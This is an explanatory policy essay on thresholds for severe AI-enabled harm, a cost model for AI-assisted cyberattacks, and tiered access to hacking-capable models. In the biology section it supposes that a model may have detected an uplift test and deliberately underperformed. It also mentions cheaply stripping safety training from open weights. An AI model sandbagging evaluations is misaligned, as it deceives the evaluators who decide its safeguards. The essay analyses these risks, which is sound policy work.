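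Defences that work against almost any respiratory virus, such as good masks and clean indoor air, don't require anyone to identify the virus first. They can stop an outbreak by bringing the average number of people each patient infects below one. But factories must make the masks, and builders must install the ventilation, years before the attack. A six-month delay can help a great deal when people only have to update software. For an engineered virus, governments need either a much longer delay or defences they started building before the delay began.

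## Where laws and companies set the threshold for severe harm

Any rule that delays a dangerous capability needs a threshold for when it applies. California's lawmakers set theirs at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be about ten times California's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

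### California and New York count single incidents

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The law's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to harm above the threshold in "a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

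The law is mainly about uplift, since it ignores information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't ban models that exceed the threshold. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

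New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's threshold of more than 50. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

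An earlier draft of SB 53 also used 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. Neither state's text explains why 50 is better or specifies how probable the harm must be. The British and Dutch limits on industrial accidents, by contrast, pair each death toll with a frequency. A developer that estimates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 60 deaths has to decide for itself whether that risk is "material".

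### Europe names the risks but gives no number

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

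Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. They set their own risk levels, but must define them in terms of what a model can do.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, systemic risks include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI thus uses California's figures for European compliance too, but leaves out the serious injuries that California counts alongside deaths. It still uses the much higher threshold for severe harm in its *Preparedness Framework*.

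### What the companies' thresholds measure

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which stricter rules or safeguards apply. The table summarises the thresholds for weapons and hacking that Anterola and colleagues quote from the frameworks of OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Anthropic (April 2026).

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
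| OpenAI, "High" | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
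| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, higher | Significantly helps expert-backed teams to do damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | None |

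In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking.

xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It focused on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That is a test of the safeguards, which a very capable model could pass and a weak one could fail.

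OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm would follow. Testers can check a capability threshold before release by having the model attack a protected network. But this test doesn't measure how many people will try the same thing or how well defenders will respond, and applying a harm threshold requires estimating both. Suppose a developer gives a strong hacking model only to 50 trusted security teams. The model may be over OpenAI's threshold while adding almost no harm. If the developer then publishes the weights, the expected harm rises sharply even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

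OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently in April 2026 because their policies differed. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a programme for vetted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same network exercise, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold. Anterola and colleagues use this contrast to argue for a shared minimum. Yet Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a stricter response than OpenAI's. A company can be cautious without a threshold, but having one lets outsiders predict the company's decision and check whether it kept its word.

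A threshold for severe harm works only if its wording is clear. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, read literally, its higher threshold for weapons might already cover many models, and said it would probably revise the text. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without any way to measure them.

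Competition can also change a threshold. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). At the same time, it stopped applying its thresholds to mass manipulation and relied on its terms of service and monitoring instead.

### A thousand frauds of $2 million each

Suppose criminals use AI to commit 1,000 separate frauds in a year and take $2 million each time. The victims lose $2 billion in total, but each fraud is only 0.2 percent of California's $1 billion threshold. Even the $25 million that Arup lost to deepfakes is a fortieth of the threshold.

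Human-run fraud falls outside SB 53 for a second reason. Theft counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a swindler who picks the victims and reads the replies probably provides that oversight. The same condition applies to cyberattacks, so an attack that did $10 billion of damage, as much as NotPetya did, might not qualify if hackers closely supervised the model. Only the weapons clause clearly covers deliberate misuse by people.

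It can also be hard to say what counts as a single incident, and the law doesn't define it. If criminals used one software flaw to rob 1,000 companies, a court would probably treat the robberies as one incident if they all happened on the same day, but it might count 1,000 incidents if they were spread over a year.

There is a good case for leaving small frauds out of these laws, because they are already crimes and governments can respond when total losses rise. But governments can do that only if someone adds up the losses. If an AI company learned that criminals had used its model to steal $5 billion in small amounts, neither state's definition of catastrophic risk would require the company to report it. European law comes closer, because it requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death or serious harm to property. However,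 it doesn't require anyone to count all the small losses.

### Adding up the harm from hacking

Anterola and colleagues tried to put capability and harm on the same scale. Their model, published in July 2026, calculates the expected harm from each of ten types of cyberattack and adds the results. Their main example is a hypothetical public release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The estimate for password theft assumes that criminals make 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million, and 12 percent of the new attempts succeed. At $10,000 each, the extra thefts cost $19.2 billion. The table gives the same calculation for the other types, some of them combined.

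| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
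| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 7,500 | 60% | $4 million | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or shared suppliers | 160 | 1% | $50 million or $500 million | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | 1.4 | 0.1% or 0.2% | $3 billion or $10 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The next step is to multiply each result by a number that depends on how the model is released, with public access set at 1. Open weights get a 2 because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automatic tools. For access limited to vetted users, the multiplier is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as customers or use front companies.

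| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year | Range if the baseline is lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public service | 100% | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.5% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
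| Internal use | Almost none | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Full public access would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year, so the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion. Filters that leave 58 percent of the exposure would not be nearly enough, but vetting would be enough if it works as well as the table assumes.

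### How far to trust the result

Nobody has measured the multipliers. Anterola and colleagues chose them and most of the other inputs, and describe the vetting figures as targets for an audit. They chose the figures for harm without AI so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion a year, an outside estimate for all cybercrime. Across the tenfold range of that estimate, the exposure a developer could allow varies from about 7 percent to 0.7 percent of public access.

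Some of these figures look implausible. Even without AI, they imply six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, costing $3 billion each, and more than one a year on a whole country, costing $10 billion. NotPetya was on that scale and is still a standard example of an exceptionally costly attack.

The 60 percent success rate against large companies is Mythos Preview's score on AISI's unmonitored network. The paper gets only 8.4 percent when it multiplies the chances of passing each stage of such an attack, and using that figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The total also excludes what defenders gain from AI. If AI defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the four simplest types, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

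Other choices make the total too low. It includes only new attempts, but existing criminals would use AI too. If their success rate at password theft rose from 10 to 12 percent, they would steal another $16 billion a year. Automation could also increase the number of attempts by far more than 20 percent.

The harm from public access stays far above $1 billion in all these variations. The result for vetted users is much less certain, because harm at the top of the baseline range would exceed $1 billion if the multipliers were 60 percent too low.

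The $1 billion limit is a poor match for the model, because SB 53 applies it to one incident and the model applies it to a year's total. The four simplest types of attack account for 73 percent of the added harm, and each averages no more than $550,000 per successful attack. Only attacks on infrastructure or a whole country average more than $1 billion, and in the model AI would add one successful attack of those two kinds about every 380 years. Attacks through shared suppliers average $500 million, so a few might also pass $1 billion. The same release could therefore add $67.9 billion of harm a year and hardly ever cause an incident covered by California's law. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

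They also propose a shared threshold for hacking that doesn't depend on these sums. Stricter safeguards would begin once an AI model completes the whole network exercise a single time within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts, which outsiders could easily check. But the harm model gives little reason to start there. It estimates that an AI model that never completes the exercise would still add $49.9 billion of harm, because it can help with password theft and email fraud. A rule meant to limit total harm would have to start much earlier, though one meant to prevent catastrophes might wait for harder tests.

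Kimi K3.1 Pro now has open weights, so there may soon be evidence to test these figures. If the multiplier for open weights is about right, annual losses should rise by more than $100 billion once criminals adopt Kimi. That is over a fifth of the $500 billion baseline, so the increase should show up in surveys of victims. If it doesn't, the figures are probably too high, or defenders are doing better than assumed.

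### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons but would not put numbers in it. Experts can estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the death toll, but nobody can check these estimates given the lack of past attacks.

The available tests don't fill the gap. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. AI already helps a great deal with choosing an agent, which mostly requires information, and models now score so high on tests of this stage that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Researchers have few good tests for the stages that probably stop most attackers, which require materials and hands-on skill.

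Trials that cover more of the process are small and hard to repeat. In one series, Anthropic found that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The differences between models could be due to chance, or a model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

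The structure of the calculation is uncertain too. As in the risk chain model, one very hard stage can keep the overall chance low. But there may be several ways to pass a stage. If there are three independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. A model that included only one of them would make the attack look too difficult.

A rough estimate like Righetti's still helps a government decide whether to stockpile masks. But a threshold that binds competing companies requires a measurement that outsiders can repeat, and there isn't one for biology yet.

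Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect the uncertainty. Stricter safeguards might apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success and the gain came from the hard physical stages. Like the companies' own thresholds, the proposal is aimed at attacks with mass casualties. California's definition starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries, so a company that waited until the proposed threshold was met could miss smaller attacks that the law already covers.

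## Who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities

When a model passes a threshold for severe harm, its developer has to decide who may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their strongest hacking tools from the general public and offer them to security teams whose identities they have checked. They can restrict access this way only because they never published the tools' weights.

### What a developer can still control after release

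A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor for misuse, limit each customer's use, ban abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The table compares five release conditions, from most restricted to most open.

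| Release condition | What the developer can prevent | What it can detect | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All outside use, unless someone steals the weights | Misuse by staff, if it keeps logs | Almost everything |
| Finished results through a product | Direct requests to the model | Attempts to push the product beyond its task | The product's access to the model |
| Vetted users | Anonymous use, and much of the work a user has no approval for | Suspicious requests from a known person or firm | One user's access, or everyone's |
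| Public service with safeguards | Many harmful requests | Suspicious patterns across accounts | Accounts, weak filters or the whole service |
| Open weights | Only what it removed before release | Almost nothing on other people's computers | Nothing, once people have copies |

In August 2026, Anthropic began letting partners build Claude Mythos 5, its most capable hacking model, into security products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair, and give customers no way to ask for an attack. Anthropic limits customers' access in this way because, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer a model directly.

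Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. A developer that withdraws a model can stop new misuse, but it can't take back an attack program that somebody has already saved.

Open weights also make safety tests less informative, because a test of the original model reveals little about the altered copies that people share. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain would still publish the weights of less capable models, because people can run these privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them independently.

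### When to restrict the capability itself

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) divides misuse into three stages: someone gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences while victims seek a remedy. For sexual deepfakes, a developer can stop its model from making them, a social network can stop people from sharing them, and the police can prosecute those responsible.

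Earlier measures tend to interfere more with legitimate use. If a developer stopped its model from writing about violence, for example, it would hinder novelists and critics as well as people writing threats. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to act at the later stages where possible. They think restricting the capability itself is most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the possible harm is especially large, later measures would not be enough on their own, and the restriction can be narrow enough to leave most legitimate use alone.

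Help with writing deceptive emails meets none of these conditions. Each fraud is fairly small, banks and email providers can stop many of them, and a filter could hardly tell a scammer's email from a salesman's. Detailed help with making a pathogen that spreads between people meets all three, because an epidemic could kill millions, vaccines take months to develop, and very few people need the information.

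Hacking is a harder case. One attack can cost billions, and software updates arrive too slowly to prevent every attack. But defenders use the same skills every day, so a broad restriction would stop a lot of useful work.

None of the three conditions covers whether attackers can get the capability elsewhere. Once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, even a well-targeted restriction may achieve little, so a developer has to consider how widely a capability has spread as well as how it does harm.

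### Letting defenders go first

A developer that refused to help with any security work would also turn away the people who repair software. *Differential access* means arranging access so that defenders gain more from a capability than attackers do. The developer promotes a low-risk capability widely, perhaps with open weights. It limits a more dangerous one to users it can identify and monitor, and gives the most dangerous only to a few selected defenders.

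Which defenders get access depends on how many people rely on them and how securely they can handle the model. A company that makes a major operating system would usually qualify on both counts. A small water company may be just as important to its customers but have nobody who could protect a hacking model from thieves. A trusted security firm could use the model on the water company's behalf and tell the company what to fix. In the strictest version, a government would keep the model to itself and use it to test the defences of important organisations.

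This strategy suits hacking better than biology. Defenders can't send out a fix for a pathogen as they can for a software flaw, so knowing early how to make the pathogen would help them much less. Anthropic accordingly loosens its limits on security work for members of its hacking programme but doesn't change the biology safeguards for any of them.

### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.

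Anthropic chose the partners partly by how many people an attack on their software would affect. For most of the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These organisations came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before they got access.

The published results differ greatly depending on what one counts. The first figure in the table comes from Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The others come from Anthropic's public records on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

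| What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified flaws that some of the partners found, April to July | At least 129,000 |
| Possible flaws found in open-source software, by 2 November | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers had published a repair | 629 |
| Flaws that Anthropic's ledger marked as "fixed" | 217 |

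VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lowest figure. Its author, Patrick Garrity, notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more repairs. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found it partly unfair. The figure of 629 includes repairs by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, and neither figure covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. But even 629 is only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

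Some of the reports were also wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of findings are valid, but KIberblick explains that this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and that duplicates count as valid.

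Anthropic has blamed a shortage of people to check the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports. Checking evidently helps, though nobody has shown that it can work for tens of thousands of findings.

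Garrity also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had used only two of them. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The programme has clearly helped defenders find flaws, but there is little evidence so far that it has reduced attacks. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

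### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older programme for vetted security teams. The combined programme has three *access tiers*, levels of permitted use that a developer grants to users who meet set requirements. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A *red team* attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

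| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers |
| What it unlocks | Studying malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins and the tools for them | High-risk tests of critical systems |
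| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews now take longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

Members of Glasswing move into the Specialized tier. New applicants don't qualify for it just by running infrastructure such as a power station, because Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

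Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations provide their business registration. Red teams must also attest that they check their staff's backgrounds, control the devices they use and use phishing-resistant logins. The tiers work much like European licences for explosives ingredients, in that everyone can get a weaker version and people who can show a need can get a stronger one.

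At every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet allow products that let those clients send requests to the model themselves.

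### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described a similar arrangement in May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, while verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as finding flaws, studying malware and testing fixes. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised break-in tests.

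OpenAI illustrated the difference with a known flaw in widely used web software. The public version won't write a program that exploits the flaw, though it may offer a tool for finding affected systems. The version for verified defenders writes the program and tests it on a practice server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live system.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more skilled, so the programme depended more on knowing who its users were than on withholding a stronger model. Even for verified defenders, the safeguards still blocked password theft, the spread of malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security to make trusted accounts harder to steal.

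The programme has since moved to stronger models. OpenAI limited the September release of GPT-6 Astra to defensive uses and planned to open its advanced functions gradually through a programme called Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first.

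TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, says customers need the highest level of Daybreak access and then a further approval to use the model. It also relays OpenAI's report that the model scored 48.5 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1 percent for its predecessor. These scores measure the model's abilities but don't show whether the programme has made anyone's software safer, which outsiders can at least investigate using Anthropic's ledger.

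### What everyone else gets

Most people use the public versions of these models. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for general use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that Fable 5's safeguards send requests about certain high-risk topics in hacking or biology to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

If a developer sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, wrongly flagging a user does less harm, because the user may still get a less expert answer. But this is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task either, or has adequate safeguards of its own. The developer has to keep checking this, because the weaker model also improves with each generation.

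Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its current public models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, block most security work. Users outside the programme can still have these models review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts.

### How Washington took control of releases

In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on powerful new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said in the order that it was not creating a licensing requirement.

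On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Mythos 5. The directive suspended all access to both models, which shut out defenders as well as possible attackers. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

These events are why the system can be called a licence in practice. A company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's product has good reason to ask for approval first, even if no law requires it. One can reply that the bans were short and that a government needs some way to stop a dangerous release. But applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the rules, whereas in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's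 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) accept that some form of government review is probably necessary, but they object to "an arbitrary process with unknown standards". They suspect that a company's relations with the White House may matter as much as its safety. The appeals court in the *Bernstein* encryption case made similar complaints about export licences in 1999.

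Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that such a system could discourage honesty. If a developer noticed that its next model was dangerously good at biology and no rule required it to tell the government, its executives might keep quiet for fear of a ban. Officials would then lose time they could have spent preparing. They recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, with standards written in advance. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect Congress to act eventually, but not in 2026.

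### Honest users who get refused

A filter that judges only the wording of a request will make mistakes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests but blocks 5 percent of the honest ones will stop about 53 honest requests for each malicious one it catches.

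Wybitul proposes combining the filter with verified facts about the user. Everyday requests would need no check, questions about advanced virology might require a university or laboratory to confirm that the person works there, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. This should reduce errors but not eliminate them. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have permitted work blocked.

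### Defenders too small to qualify

Identity checks favour large organisations that have certificates, lawyers and security staff. An individual, however skilled, can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm can qualify for it if it has existed for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

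Both companies have tried to reach defenders who can't manage this. Anthropic has set up a fund of $35 million in credits for its models, for groups that secure open-source software. It also offers free scans to open-source projects and has begun sending engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced free licences, half-price use and extra help for American federal, state, local and tribal governments.

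Products that return finished results may help small organisations most, since they require no hacking skill. But someone still has to install the repairs, so a hospital with two computer technicians may benefit more from a third technician than from a list of 500 flaws.

### Private companies picking winners

Access to the best models is now a commercial advantage in computer security, and two companies largely decide who gets it. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that Anthropic turned down could lose customers to a rival with access, even if it was the better firm.

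Anthropic's published requirements improve on private lobbying because applicants can now see what they must prove. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic also makes the second decision. Toh and Jain would have public bodies set the tiers instead. That would make the decisions more accountable, but the events of June make it hard to assume that a government would be neutral. Whoever decides, written criteria and an independent appeal would make favouritism harder.

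### Privacy and false identities

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Their requests may reveal unfixed flaws in a client's systems, so stored records of those requests would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention for internal work, and plans to let others keep the records on cloud systems they control. Both options reduce the risk from a break-in at Anthropic, but the company would find misuse harder to investigate without any records.

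Identity checks can also fail, as when American investigators used a fake company to get a radioactive materials licence. Suppose 50 hostile groups apply for access to a model, the checks stop 90 percent of them, and monitoring catches four of the remaining five before they do any damage. If the model helps with hacking, the one group that gets through might add little to the yearly total of harm, because criminals already have many other hacking tools. If the model could help start an epidemic, letting even one group through would be unacceptable.

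Even for hacking, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, as estimated earlier, which leaves little room for error. This is a reason to keep the strongest tiers small and to check what members do after they join. Anthropic does both by capping the number of users and requiring records.

### Open weights go round the gate

Someone who fails Anthropic's identity check can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks. This is the most serious objection to access tiers for hacking capabilities, and better vetting can't address it.

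Supporters can reply that the tiers were always meant to give defenders time to adapt, and that defenders got about seven months. The companies also keep releasing stronger models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, for which restricting access still makes a difference.

Restrictions should therefore loosen as the capability spreads. Now that anyone can download a model as good as Mythos 5, strict limits on equally capable hosted models mainly hinder honest users, who are more likely to respect them. Some limits may still be worthwhile, because hosted models are easier to use and many criminals are unskilled.

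A government could instead try to stop the open releases. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think U.S. officials could ban open models that American companies develop or host, and might do so in a panic. To avoid a panicked ban, they want CAISI to prepare tests that assume users will remove the safeguards. They concede that the standard for clearing an open model could then be prohibitively high. An American ban also wouldn't bind Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi.

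### Why keeping a model internal is not enough

One alternative is not to release the most dangerous models at all. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The remaining risks of deliberate misuse come from theft and insiders. A foreign state can try to steal the weights, and an employee with legitimate access can misuse the model. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was likewise an insider, at an army laboratory. The company's leaders could also use the model to gain an unfair advantage over rivals or governments. Logs, limits on each employee's access and strong protection of the weights reduce these risks, but outsiders can't easily check whether a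 company has these safeguards.

Rules that apply at release also don't cover models that companies keep internal. A government review that starts 30 days before release never starts if there is no release, and officials may not know what to prepare for. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly argue that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally. Secrecy also delays defenders, who can't use a model they have never heard of to repair flaws.

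### Matching the control to the risk

The best control depends on the risk profile and how many people already have the capability. Developers can control the model while only a few of them have the capability, but after it spreads, society has to rely mostly on defences outside the model.

In the table, "evidence" means someone has measured the control or observed it in use. "Judgement" means the case rests on reasoning or on comparison with another technology.

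| Risk profile | Who has the capability | Suitable control | What supports the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes | A few developers | Public service with safeguards, and closure of abusive accounts | **Mostly judgement.** The flood of images from Grok shows what weak safeguards can allow |
| Diffuse | Almost anyone | Criminal law, duties on banks and websites, and better counts of losses | **Judgement.** Most of these laws are too new to assess |
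| Mixed, such as hacking | One or two developers | Early access for defenders of widely used software | **Evidence** that defenders find more flaws, **judgement** that attacks will fall |
| Mixed | Several developers, but no open weights | Access tiers for professionals and filters for the public | **Judgement.** Nobody has measured how many attackers the tiers stop |
| Mixed | Almost anyone | Faster repairs, help for small defenders, and looser limits on equally capable hosted models | **Evidence** from real attacks that basic defences work, **judgement** on looser limits |
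| Catastrophic, such as help with making a pathogen | A few developers | Strict filters, well-protected weights, and access only for verified researchers who need it | **Judgement**, partly by comparison with nuclear material |
| Catastrophic | Almost anyone | DNA screening, clean indoor air, masks and vaccines, all prepared in advance | **Evidence** that screening can catch dangerous orders but often misses them, **judgement** on how many attacks these measures would stop |
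| Unknown | One developer | A short period of internal testing, then vetted users | **Judgement** |
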